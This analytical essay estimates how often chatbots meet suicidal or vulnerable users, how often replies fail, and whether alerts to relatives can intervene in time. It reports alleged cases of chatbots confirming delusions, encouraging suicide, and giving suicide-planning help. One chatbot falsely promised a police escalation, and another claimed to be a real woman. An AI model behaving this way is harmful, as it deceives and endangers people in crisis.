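These quantities can be far apart. Suppose 10,000 people tell a chatbot on the same night that they are thinking of suicide, and it answers 300 of them badly. Three of the 10,000 die within a week, one of them after a bad reply, and that person might have died anyway. A newspaper could accurately report any of these four numbers, even though the chatbot may have caused no deaths.

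Companies have estimated how many users are at risk, and researchers have roughly estimated how common bad replies are. Counts of deaths and injuries are very incomplete, and nobody has measured how many of them the replies caused.

### How many people at risk talk to chatbots?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the most widely quoted estimates. In a given week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users had conversations with explicit signs that they might be planning or intending suicide, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages came to 1.2 million and 560,000 people, as *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* reported. Some people belong to both groups, so the two numbers can't be added.

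OpenAI does not seem to have published newer percentages, but ChatGPT has many more users now. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put the number at more than 900 million a week in February. IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据：周活跃用户达12亿，两个月新增2亿* (2026) quotes Adam Fry, OpenAI's head of consumer products, as saying it was 1.2 billion by November. If the percentages have stayed the same, 1.8 million people a week now show signs of suicidal planning, and 840,000 show possible signs of psychosis or mania. That assumption is very uncertain, since the newest users may differ from the earlier ones.

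The percentages were already uncertain, because these conversations are so rare that even a very accurate filter will produce many false alarms. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 users are planning suicide, and the filter catches 90 of them. If it also wrongly flags 60 of the other 99,900, it flags 150 people, or 0.15%. This matches OpenAI's published figure, yet 40% of those people were flagged wrongly. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to catch enough of the real cases, but it doesn't say how many.

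A weekly figure is also a poor guide to how many people are at risk over a year. The yearly total would be 1.2 million if the same people came back every week, and 62 million if they were different people each week. The actual total must be somewhere between, and only OpenAI has the data to work it out.

Estimates of how many people use chatbots for mental health support in general vary even more. Bodner, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support*, found reports ranging from 3% to 70% of AI users and settled on 27%. epocrates' *Defining mental health use of AI* (2026) summarises a study by McBain and colleagues of 620,699 ChatGPT conversations that users had made public. Only 0.21% of the conversations involved a real person seeking help with a psychological problem, while 4.90% touched on mental health at all.

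The figures of 27% of people and 0.21% of conversations are compatible. Someone who has 500 conversations in a year, one of them about feeling depressed, counts as using AI for mental health support, but only 0.2% of their conversations are about it. The 4.90% figure is less reliable. In a check against 370 conversations that people had coded, the classifier wrongly flagged about 5% of those that should not have counted. If it had the same error rate on the full collection, false alarms alone could produce a figure of about 5%.

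### What did Anthropic find in Claude conversations?

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for a broader risk, which they call disempowerment, in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They wanted to know how often a chatbot might lead people to form false beliefs, make moral judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. One language model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one graded the rest on a scale from "none" to "severe". Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic.

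About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%, or roughly 1,100 in the whole sample) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion. About one in 300, or roughly 5,000, showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, a category that includes people in acute crisis.

The study also looked for evidence that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations (about 720), users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% (about 270), they had apparently acted in a way that did not reflect their values. Some users had acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed. Others had sent a message that Claude wrote for them and then regretted it, which can be painful but is much less serious than a death or the loss of a home.

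Sharma and colleagues consider these figures a lower bound, because a person who regrets following advice may never return to tell the chatbot. This affects the harms discussed here the most, since someone who has been badly hurt is especially unlikely to continue the conversation.

The grading is also uncertain. More than 95% of the model's grades were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, and a "severe" grade counts as agreement by this measure even if a human would have chosen "moderate". Severe cases are so rare that a modest number of such mistakes could change the rate considerably.

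About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with about 5% of those about health and wellness and under 1% of those about software. Software made up around 40% of all use, so the average across all Claude conversations is much lower than the risk to someone asking about a break-up.

This study comes closer than OpenAI's to measuring what happens in one conversation, because the researchers graded each conversation separately. But the grades don't show whether anyone acted before leaving the chat.

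### How many replies are bad?

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, made the most ambitious attempt to count bad chatbot replies about suicide and self-harm. They found no public source with complete data on such conversations in the United States, so they combined several partial sources.

The researchers started with ChatGPT's weekly users, who numbered about 850 million in December 2025. About 18% of them, or 153 million, were in the United States. ChatGPT received a little over 60% of the web traffic to the main chatbots, so the researchers scaled this up to 243 million Americans using any chatbot. Applying OpenAI's 0.15% to that number gives about 365,000 risky conversations a week. The same method gives about 51,000 a week for January 2024. Adding up the months produced totals of about 4 million for 2024 and 12 million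 for 2025.

One estimate of how often the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it is based on the results of OpenAI's safety tests. It assumes that 60% of replies were bad until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year.

| US conversations about suicide or self-harm | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risky conversations | 4 million | 12 million |
| Share in which the chatbot failed | 60% | 33% |
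| Conversations in which it failed | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| The same, if the true failure rate were a tenth as high | 240,000 | 400,000 |

The last row is an illustration, and the others follow Mengesha and colleagues. By their estimate, each conversation was much less likely to go wrong in 2025 than in 2024, but chatbots failed in 1.6 million more conversations because use grew faster than the replies improved.

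The failure rates are the weakest part of the calculation. OpenAI chose its test conversations because they were likely to produce undesired responses, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. It also counts any reply that falls short of its guidelines as undesired, including replies that discourage self-harm but do so clumsily. The totals of 2.4 and 4 million are therefore probably too high, perhaps by a lot.

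The number of risky conversations may also be too high. The figure of 243 million equals about seven in ten people of all ages in the United States, and it probably counts someone who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini twice. False alarms in OpenAI's 0.15% would inflate the total further.

Other errors lower the estimate. OpenAI's percentage leaves out people who only hint at suicide, and the method counts a person once even if they have five such conversations in a week. Chatbots that play characters may also respond worse than ChatGPT did.

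The trend is more believable than the totals, because an error that affects both years equally does not change the comparison. But the increase from 4 to 12 million reflects only the growth in users, since Mengesha and colleagues used the same 0.15% for both years. The estimated drop in bad replies from 20% to 8% has some support from real conversations, since OpenAI says undesired responses about suicide and self-harm fell by a similar proportion, about 65%, after its autumn 2025 changes. The larger drop from 60% to 20% has no such support. Mengesha and colleagues gave only a 59% weight to their conclusion that use was growing while harm per conversation was falling.

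Even if all 4 million failures in 2025 were real, very few could have ended in death. About 49,000 people die by suicide in the United States each year. If each had received a bad reply first, which is impossible, there would still be about 80 bad replies for each death.

### What happens in ordinary conversations?

In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) examined real conversations instead of test questions. Their sample was 20,000 conversations with Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support, half from September 2025 and half from December. Several of the researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash.

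A language model flagged 800 conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Ash's own safety filter had caught 456 of these. Clinicians read the 344 it had not caught and confirmed that 80 involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Ash had still given crisis resources in 77 of the 80. The three failures all involved self-harm without suicidal intent.

Three failures in 80 is just under 4%, far below the 60% that Mengesha and colleagues assumed for older versions of ChatGPT. But Ash is a specialised product, and the two studies measured different things. Stamatis and colleagues checked whether Ash had given crisis resources, and a chatbot can do that and still respond terribly, as happened in Zane Shamblin's last conversation.

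The researchers also had clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations. Six involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and Ash gave crisis resources in all six. The researchers conclude that Ash probably fails in no more than 0.5% of all conversations. But only 1% of the sampled conversations were risky, so a failure rate of 0.5% overall would mean failing half of the people who needed help. Six successes are too few to rule out a failure rate above 40% among people at risk. The 80 confirmed cases are better evidence that the true rate is much lower.

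None of these studies covers dangerous medical or financial advice. The best figures for medical questions come from the donated ChatGPT histories, in which an automatic grader rated about a fifth of health conversations high-risk. Nobody seems to have published a comparable rate for advice about debt, gambling or quitting a job.

### Why do incident databases contain so few cases?

Two public databases collect reports of harm from AI. Contributors send news stories to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide what to include. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a larger monitor that collects and sorts news stories automatically.

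Mengesha and colleagues searched for cases in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Of those 12, only six described individual people. Three reported safety tests, and three covered broad patterns, including one about OpenAI's own statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. Two of the broad entries raised the estimated number of harms in 2025 to between 10,014 and 110,025, so the totals mean little unless someone reads the entries.

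A search of the OECD's monitor for American cases found eight entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and broad stories, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The monitor can treat articles that appear more than four days apart as separate events, so a death and the lawsuit over it may become two entries. One entry can also cover many people. The OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits Over ChatGPT-Linked Suicides and Psychological Harm* (2025), for example, includes seven lawsuits and four suicides.

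A handful of cases a year is surely an undercount. Before a death reaches a database, someone has to notice that a chatbot was involved, keep the record and tell people about it. A journalist then has to write a story, and the people who run the database have to find and accept it. If half of the cases were lost at each of these six steps, only one in 64 would remain. Sophie Rottenberg's family found her conversations months after she died, and many families never look or can't unlock the phone. Cases outside the English-speaking world are also less likely to appear.

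The databases therefore give a minimum for the number of people who came to harm after using a chatbot. Because they include allegations, an entry does not establish that a chatbot caused the harm, and the number of deaths that chatbots caused could in principle be lower than the number of entries.

Lawsuits give another partial count. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports that a San Francisco judge coordinated 13 cases against OpenAI in early 2026. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report that Tech Justice Law and its partners had filed a dozen suits before October and then filed four more in one week. These numbers overlap, include some plaintiffs who survived, and depend on who finds a lawyer.

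Medical records avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on lawyers or journalists. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a search for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT" in the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in central Denmark. A chatbot seemed to have worsened the illness of 38 patients, about one in 1,400, most often by strengthening delusions. The search could find only cases that staff had written down, and the study does not show how many of the patients used chatbots. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the study and also described the man with the stock-market delusion, calls the 38 "the tip of the iceberg" but says the study does not prove the chatbots were to blame.

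The Danish study also found that some patients used chatbots in ways that may have helped them, for instance to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely. A count of harms alone can't show whether chatbots leave psychiatric patients better or worse off overall.

### How many users would die without any chatbot effect?

ChatGPT has so many users that thousands of them will die by suicide each year even if it has no effect on anyone. According to the World Health Organization, about 9 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year worldwide. Applied to 900 million weekly users, that rate gives:

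$$900{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{9}{100{,}000} = 81{,}000 \text{ deaths a year}$$

That is more than 1,500 a week. With 1.2 billion users, the figure rises to 108,000 a year. The real number could be quite different, because users are not a random sample of humanity. For example, few of them are young children, who hardly ever die by suicide, and this alone would make the rate among users higher than average.

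If the average user opens ChatGPT on two days a week, about 23,000 of these 81,000 people would, by coincidence alone, have used it on the day they died. A death soon after a conversation is therefore very weak evidence that the conversation contributed to it.

The contents of a conversation can be much stronger evidence than the fact that it took place. Shamblin used AI apps for most of the day, so his use of ChatGPT on the night he died could easily be a coincidence. But coincidence does not explain why ChatGPT told him he was ready, and the base rate is no reason to think that telling him this was harmless.

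By the same calculation, a large effect could go unnoticed. If ChatGPT raised its users' risk of suicide by 1%, about 810 more people would die each year, far more than in all the publicly documented cases combined. Yet suicides worldwide would rise by only about 0.1%, too small a change to detect in national statistics. If ChatGPT lowered the risk by 1%, it would prevent about 810 deaths a year, and the people saved would be even harder to identify. The few known cases are compatible with either effect.

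OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% means that, of 900 million users, 1.35 million a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If about 1,560 users die by suicide in an average week, then even if OpenAI's filter picked out all of them, only about one in 870 of the people it picked out would die that week. A chatbot or a reviewer therefore can't tell from these signs alone who is about to act.

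### How many known deaths fit the single-conversation pattern?

Press reports, lawsuits and police statements up to November 2026 describe at least 20 chatbot users who died after conversations that someone has linked to their deaths. The count excludes cases in which a user killed or attacked another person. It is certainly incomplete, and assigning a death to a group sometimes requires judgement.

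| How the harm developed | Deaths | People |
|---|---|---|
| Influence built up over many conversations or a long thread | 13 | Zane Shamblin, Adam Raine, Alice Carrier, Sewell Setzer, Sophie Rottenberg, Austin Gordon, Joshua Enneking and six others |
| The user followed a chatbot's plan for weeks | 1 | Bowen Wan |
| The decisive advice came in the last session | 1 | Sam Nelson |
| Public accounts give too little detail | 5 | Mathias Habib and four others |

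Only Nelson's death fits the strict definition reasonably well. Even if Shamblin's death and all five unclear ones were included, the single-conversation group would contain seven of the 20.

The six others in the largest group include a Belgian man who exchanged messages with a chatbot for six weeks in 2023, and Jonathan Gavalas, who came to believe that Google's Gemini was his wife. They also include Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old who died after a fall on his way to meet a Meta chatbot that had told him it was a real woman. His family knew about the trip and tried to stop him, so others had a chance to step in before he died.

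Some cases are unclear. Police say two young women who died in India had both used ChatGPT to look for information about suicide. If they did this just before they died, the timing would fit a single-conversation harm. But they might have found the same information with a search engine, in which case the chatbot would have made little difference. Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died in April 2026, and his parents sued OpenAI that October. They say he had discussed death and suicide with ChatGPT, but it is unclear from public accounts how long this went on.

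Clinicians have noticed a similar pattern. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a minority of users who drift into delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, and argues that risk rarely appears at a single tipping point. The paper draws partly on publicly reported cases, so it doesn't independently confirm that sudden harm is rare.

Public cases probably overstate the share of harm that develops slowly. A family that finds thousands of pages of affectionate messages becomes suspicious, and lawyers and journalists can use those messages in a complaint or a story. If someone asked one question about a medicine, got a wrong answer and died that night, the chat would be only a few lines long, nobody would have a reason to open it, and the death certificate would record an accidental overdose.

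Nelson's death might have looked like any other overdose if he had asked ChatGPT only the last of his many questions about drugs. To find out how many deaths follow a single conversation like that, coroners would have to check the chats from a person's last day as routinely as they order a toxicology test.

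## Can anyone step in before the harm is done?

Whether anyone can step in depends on how long a crisis lasts and how quickly a warning gets from the chat to someone who can help. Psychiatrists have studied how long crises last by interviewing people who survived a suicide attempt. The warning has to pass through several stages, and OpenAI has published a target only for its own part. It aims to review a case and send an alert within an hour.

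### How long does a suicidal crisis last?

For *The Duration of the Suicidal Process* (2009), Deisenhammer, Ing and colleagues interviewed 82 patients at a university hospital in Innsbruck, Austria, within three days of a suicide attempt. Nearly half said that ten minutes or less had passed between the first thought of suicide in that crisis and the attempt. Almost three quarters said they made the attempt within ten minutes of deciding to.

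Two other studies found similarly short crises. *When?*, from Harvard's suicide prevention project Means Matter, summarises one of them, a 2001 study by Simon and colleagues of people who had nearly died. *Duration of suicide process among suicide attempters*, by Kattimani, Sarkar and colleagues, covers about 320 people in India.

| Study | Period measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deisenhammer and colleagues | First thought to attempt | 47.6% took 10 minutes or less |
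| Deisenhammer and colleagues | Decision to attempt | 74.4% took 10 minutes or less |
| Simon and colleagues, in Means Matter | Decision to attempt | 24% took under 5 minutes, and 71% took an hour or less |
| Kattimani and colleagues | The whole suicidal process | Half took 30 minutes or less |

All of these people survived, and those who die may take longer to decide. In Innsbruck, patients whose crisis had lasted more than ten minutes had been more intent on dying. Survivors may also misremember the crisis or play down how much they had planned.

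By contrast, *The forever decision* (2024), another study of survivors, found that the suicidal process often spans years, which leaves ample opportunity to intervene. The findings are compatible because the studies measure from different starting points. Someone can have suicidal thoughts for ten years and then attempt suicide within ten minutes of deciding to. Adam Raine's messages, for example, allegedly gave OpenAI months of warning, but his last exchange left very little time to intervene.

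Even in a short crisis, other people are often within reach. In Innsbruck, 80 of the 82 patients said they could have contacted someone, and 63 did have some contact, mostly by phone with a partner, relative or friend. Only 16 of those 63 told the other person that they wanted to die. Users may tell a chatbot what they don't tell their relatives, as Sophie Rottenberg did, so an alert could in principle give a relative information that the user would leave out of a phone call.

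The decision to attempt suicide may also be less firm than it looks. In *Exploring the ambivalence model of suicidality among Iranian patients*, a small interview study, 12 of 15 participants described the decision as sudden, and some still had doubts when they made it. A friend who calls at that point may be able to change what happens.

### What can a delay achieve?

Most people who survive a suicide attempt do not later die by suicide. Means Matter's *Attempters' Longterm Survival* cites a 2002 review of 90 studies of people who received medical care after an attempt. About 7% eventually died by suicide, 23% made another attempt and survived, and 70% made no further attempt. *Suicide mortality after a nonfatal suicide attempt* (Demesmaeker, Chazard and colleagues, 2022) combined 41 studies and found that 2.8% had died by suicide after one year and 7.4% after ten.

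Getting someone through one night therefore often saves them for good, but they still need help afterwards, because the 2.8% risk of suicide in the first year is about 300 times the worldwide rate. These studies leave out people who died at their first attempt, so we can't know from them exactly how those people would have fared if someone had reached them in time.

### How does an alert reach a relative?

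OpenAI began offering alerts to parents in September 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), a parent and teenager must first agree to link their accounts. If automated systems detect that the teenager may be thinking about self-harm, a small trained team reviews the situation. If the team sees signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parents by email, text and phone notification, unless they have opted out. The Star's *What we know about ChatGPT's new parental controls* (2025) notes that OpenAI did not say who the reviewers were, and that teenagers can bypass the controls.

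Trusted Contact, which OpenAI launched in May 2026, works much the same way for adults. The user names one adult, who has a week to accept the invitation. The feature does nothing until that person accepts, so it is unlikely to help someone who first sets it up during a late-night crisis.

When the automated system detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. Reviewers then decide whether to send an alert. OpenAI keeps the alert short, giving the general reason for concern but nothing from the chat. Probably only the suggestion to the user is fast enough for a ten-minute crisis. But it might backfire, because someone who doesn't want to be stopped could close the chat.

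Few people may know the feature exists. When an NPR producer signed up for ChatGPT in September 2026, nothing during the process mentioned Trusted Contact. When she asked about it in a voice chat, ChatGPT suggested she might be thinking of another app. It acknowledged the feature only after a reporter insisted. OpenAI told NPR that Trusted Contact did not yet work in voice chats, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to people who type about suicidal thoughts. The company said adoption was good but gave no numbers.

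People who have lived through suicidal crises seem to want something like this. Ursula Whiteside, who runs a suicide prevention charity, told NPR that members of its peer support groups liked the idea of choosing a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist at the University of Alabama, was less sure that it would reach people who had never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts. Such people often believe they are a burden, which gives them a reason not to name anyone.

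Even if the user has named a contact, an hour for review is only part of the delay. Suppose ChatGPT flags a message at 1 a.m. and a reviewer approves an alert at 1:40. If the user's sister has silenced her phone, she may not see the alert until seven. Once she sees it, she still has to reach the user or find someone nearby who can.

Trusted Contact could have been fast enough for Zane Shamblin, who told ChatGPT about his plan hours before he died. It would probably have been too slow to respond to the photograph that Raine allegedly sent at 4:33 a.m. It might not have been triggered at all for Sam Nelson, because it responds to signs of self-harm and he was asking how to feel less sick. Nelson's death fits the single-conversation pattern best, but it falls largely outside the system OpenAI has built for emergencies, as would a gambler's last bet or a resignation email.

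### Joshua Enneking's last day

Joshua Enneking died by suicide in August 2025, before either kind of alert was available. His mother, Karen Enneking, is suing OpenAI and Sam Altman. Most public information about his chats comes from her lawyers, whose account appears in Tech Justice Law's *Enneking v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*.

The lawyers allege that over several months ChatGPT affirmed his feeling that suicide was the only way out and gave him practical help with a plan. It had also told him that if he described a specific, imminent plan, the chat would be escalated so that the police could intervene. On the day he died, he allegedly spent hours giving it those details, but nobody came.

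His lawyers call this a clear cry for help, which is an inference about his state of mind that a transcript can't prove. But if he was waiting for someone to come, the false promise was worse than no promise, because he might otherwise have used those hours to call someone who would have come.

The alleged promise also contradicted OpenAI's policy of not referring self-harm cases to the police, which the company justified on privacy grounds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*. The lawyers say there was no human review system.

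A language model can make such a promise without the company's approval, because it can generate a plausible description of an emergency procedure that doesn't exist. ChatGPT made the opposite mistake with NPR's producer when it denied having a feature that did exist. Someone in danger shouldn't have to rely on a chatbot to find out who is monitoring the conversation.

If the lawyers' account is right, a reviewer who read the chat within an hour could have alerted a relative while Enneking was still writing. His case therefore looks like a failure to use the time available.

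The suit accuses OpenAI of encouraging suicide, wrongful death, defective design, negligence and unfair business practices. It asks for damages and a court order, and is part of the coordinated proceeding in California. In February 2026, OpenAI asked people to reserve judgement on the cases in that proceeding, saying that initial filings often leave out relevant circumstances.

### Did the parental alerts work in tests?

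In October 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reported that parental alerts mostly failed in tests. The institute belongs to Common Sense Media, an American group that campaigns for children's online safety. Testers created more than a dozen new teenage accounts, linked them to parents' accounts, and posed as teenagers in crisis.

Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, reports the institute's account of test conversations, none of which produced an alert. One tester posed as a 13-year-old and talked for 15 minutes about harming herself. On another account, a tester spoke of needing to make a plan to "end it" during a half-hour test. Other conversations lasted an hour.

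A separate part of the testing used 450 prompts about eating disorders, self-harm and suicide. According to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026), child and adolescent psychiatrists had judged in advance that 251 of them warranted a crisis resource. The testers received two parent alerts, with no follow-up to either as the sensitive conversations continued. Across all its testing, the institute received four alerts, all on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations.

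An OpenAI spokesperson objected to the method in NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026), saying that linking two accounts can take several hours and that the testers had not waited long enough. The company says it uses this time to confirm the parent's identity, so that it doesn't link a child to the wrong adult. It has committed to sending alerts in less than an hour once the accounts are linked.

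The institute replied that some accounts had been linked for more than three hours without an alert. That may not settle the dispute, since "several hours" could mean more than three. OpenAI could settle it by publishing when each link became active and whether its systems flagged the conversations.

The two alerts don't establish a failure rate either. A message can call for a hotline number but not a call to a parent, and one alert could cover many messages in the same conversation. The hour-long conversations are more worrying, if the links were active. Even then, an outside tester can't tell whether the automated system missed the messages or a reviewer read them and decided not to send an alert.

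The institute suspects that alerts depend more on an account's history than on the severity of what a teenager writes. Four alerts are too few to establish this. If it is true, the system will work best when a teenager's condition worsens slowly and worst when a teenager first discloses a crisis, which may be when there is the least time to step in.

This system never reaches some teenagers. Over a week, testers sent about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to adults, strongly hinting that the users were children. ChatGPT never moved those accounts to its teenage mode, even after testers repeatedly wrote that they were 13.

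### How many alerts would be false?

A company could make alerts more sensitive, but it would send many more to the wrong people. The following figures are illustrative, except for OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning in a given week.

Of one million users, 1,500 would be at risk. A system that detects 95% of them would raise 1,425 true alerts. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 998,500 users, it would raise 9,985 false ones:

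$$\frac{1{,}425}{1{,}425 + 9{,}985} \approx 12.5\%$$

Only about one alert in eight would be right. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each alert, the workload depends heavily on the false-alarm rate:

| False-alarm rate | Alerts a week per million users | Share that are right | Hours of review a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11,410 | 12.5% | 951 |
| 0.1% | 2,424 | 58.8% | 202 |
| 0.01% | 1,525 | 93.5% | 127 |

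With a billion weekly users, somewhat fewer than ChatGPT has now, the top row would require about 24,000 reviewers working 40 hours a week, and the bottom row about 3,200. In practice, a company usually lowers the false-alarm rate by requiring stronger signs of danger, so it also misses more people who are at risk. The table leaves this out by keeping detection at 95%.

OpenAI would need far fewer reviewers if it checked only the users who have named a contact to alert. If one user in 50 had named one, and those users were typical, even the scenario in the top row would require only about 475 reviewers. But the other 49 would get no human review. Reviewers would also have to be working when the alerts arrive, and the average workload is a poor guide to the queue at three in the morning.

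Even a true alert rarely means that the person will die that week, and psychiatrists have similar trouble predicting suicide among patients they know. *Suicide prediction, prevention, and the blame culture*, a review by Beezhold, Porter and colleagues (2025), cites research in which fewer than 2% of psychiatric inpatients rated high-risk later died by suicide, while many of those who did die had received a lower rating. British guidance tells clinicians not to use risk scales to predict suicide. A chatbot company has an easier task in one respect, because it can respond to what a person has written without predicting who will die. If a user says they plan to kill themselves tonight, a reviewer doesn't need a risk score to see why someone should call.

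### Is a false alarm worth the intrusion?

The answer depends mostly on what the alert sets in motion. Let $p$ be the chance that an alert is right, $B$ the average benefit of responding to a true one, and $C$ the cost of responding to a false one. Responding is worthwhile when:

$$pB > (1-p)C$$

If one alert in eight is right, the benefit of a true alert must be more than seven times the harm of a false one for alerts to do more good than harm. A text asking a friend to check in easily meets that standard, because most false alarms would lead to one awkward phone call. Sending the police to the same people is much harder to justify. At the 1% false-alarm rate, the police would make nearly 10,000 unnecessary visits a week for every million users.

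Police visits can be dangerous even when the concern is justified. Officers may frighten or injure someone in crisis, or take them to hospital against their will, and fear of this can stop people from asking for help. Alice Carrier rejected a crisis line partly because she expected it to call the police. A visit may also achieve little, as when the police checked on Shamblin five weeks before he died.

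Emergency services should remain an option, though, because if someone has described an imminent plan and no relative answers the phone, there may be nobody else to send. In its 2025 announcement of parental controls, OpenAI said it was working out when to contact the police or other emergency services if a life was in danger and it couldn't reach a parent. A trained mental health crisis team would usually be a better choice if one can arrive in time.

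Privacy is the other main objection. Some people tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts because they think it won't tell anyone. If they learn that it might, they may stop mentioning those thoughts or move to a service with weaker safeguards. Therapists face a similar problem because, as Axios notes, they must report patients who are a danger to themselves. But a therapist can ask questions and judge the answers, while a reviewer at OpenAI has to decide by reading a stranger's chat.

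Trusted Contact partly addresses this objection, since the user chooses to take part, picks the contact and can remove them at any time. The alert also leaves out the chat, so a relative can't read the user's most private messages. But a contact who learns only that self-harm came up may not realise that they need to go to the user at once.

Teenagers have less choice about who receives an alert, and some are in danger because of the parent who would get it. Adults can also choose a contact who is involved in the crisis. Carrier might well have chosen her partner, even though a quarrel between them had brought on her last crisis. Letting users name a second contact, which OpenAI's current rules don't allow, would help when the first is asleep or involved in the crisis.

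### What does the law require?

New York's and California's companion-chatbot laws require operators to respond to suicidal users, but neither law, as passed, requires a human to read the conversation or alert anyone. New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, covers chatbots designed to sustain a relationship with the user. Operators must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service. They must also regularly remind users that they are not talking to a human.

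California's law, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including a referral to a crisis service when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. They must publish this procedure and, from July 2027, report each year how many referrals they made. People injured by a violation can sue. The annual reports could give better evidence of how often people in danger talk to chatbots, though they won't show what happened to those people afterwards.

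A chatbot could comply with the referral rules in both states by showing a hotline number. In a ten-minute crisis, that may be the only help that can arrive in time, but the person in danger still has to make the call.

China's internet regulator proposed a much stronger duty in December 2025. Its draft rules for humanlike chatbots would require companies to have a human take over the conversation, and to notify a guardian or emergency contact, when a user explicitly threatens suicide or self-harm. The draft is not binding, and the final rules may be weaker, since China softened its 2023 rules on generative AI before they took effect.

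Having a person take over the chat would remove much of the delay, because help would begin there without waiting for a relative to wake up. But it would require an extremely accurate filter. At the 1% false-alarm rate, a service with a billion weekly users would need people to take over about 68,000 conversations an hour.

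## How well do chatbots now respond to someone in danger?

When someone may act within minutes, the chatbot's next reply is often their only protection. Newer models respond much better than older ones to users who are obviously in crisis, but they still often miss danger that a user only hints at. Almost all the evidence comes from tests with invented users, so nobody can say how many lives the improvements have saved.

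### What should a reply do?

Suppose someone writes late at night that they have lost their job and their family would be better off without them, then asks a practical question about something dangerous in the house. A good reply must take the earlier remarks into account and leave out any detail that would help the person hurt themselves. It should slow them down, for instance by asking directly whether they are thinking of suicide and suggesting that they move away from the danger. It should also direct them to another person, by giving a crisis number or asking who could come over now. The reply must be only a few sentences long, because a frightened person may not read a long answer.

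The right reply is not always obvious because, as Anthropic points out, users' intentions are often ambiguous. A worried parent and a novelist might ask the same practical question.

As in the study of donated health conversations, a language model usually grades the replies against written rules, and clinicians check only a sample. The scores depend heavily on the rules. In its 2025 tests, OpenAI mainly measured whether a reply avoided everything its policies disallow. A cold reply that never mentions another person might pass that test, but it would fail one that requires the chatbot to ask about the danger and direct the user to help.

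### OpenAI's scores since October 2025

OpenAI updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, on 3 October 2025. It tested the new version on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, and its automatic grader rated 91% of the replies as compliant with its guidelines, up from 77% for the August version. OpenAI also had clinicians compare the update with the older GPT-4o on 630 replies on these topics, and they found 52% fewer undesired responses from the update.

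Across all the mental health topics they reviewed, the clinicians reached the same verdict on 71 to 77% of replies. This is only moderate agreement, since two people tossing coins would agree half the time. The improvement is probably too large to be explained by differences in the clinicians' judgment, but the 91% doesn't mean that clinicians would approve of 91% of the replies.

The choice of test conversations also favours the newer model. OpenAI deliberately used difficult conversations, presumably ones where its existing models did badly. A new model that failed just as often overall, but on different conversations, would look better on this test. This could explain some of the gain but is unlikely to explain all of it, especially since the clinicians also saw an improvement.

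In May 2026 OpenAI focused on warning signs that are spread over many messages or several chats. If on Monday someone describes a plan to end their life, and on Wednesday they ask a question that looks ordinary, a safety summary of the earlier chat should let ChatGPT recognise the danger, withhold the answer and ask how the person is.

OpenAI reports that the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations. Accuracy matters because a mistaken summary could make ChatGPT treat a novelist as suicidal, or leave out the date someone had chosen for suicide. In ordinary chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries.

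OpenAI says that the May changes improved safe responses in difficult cases involving suicide and self-harm by 50% within long conversations and by 39% across separate ones. It does not give the rates before and after. An increase from 20% to 30% would be a 50% improvement, and so would an increase from 60% to 90%, but the first would still leave 70% of responses unsafe and the second 10%.

If the rate of safe responses in these long test conversations rose by half, it can't have started above 67%, because it can't end above 100%. ChatGPT must therefore have failed in at least a third of them before the update. By the same reasoning, it must have failed in at least 28% of the tests across separate conversations.

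That seems to conflict with OpenAI's claim in October 2025 that its latest models were over 95% reliable in long conversations. The results probably differ because the October test used conversations in which someone openly asked for instructions for suicide or self-harm, while the May test used requests that became alarming only in light of earlier messages.

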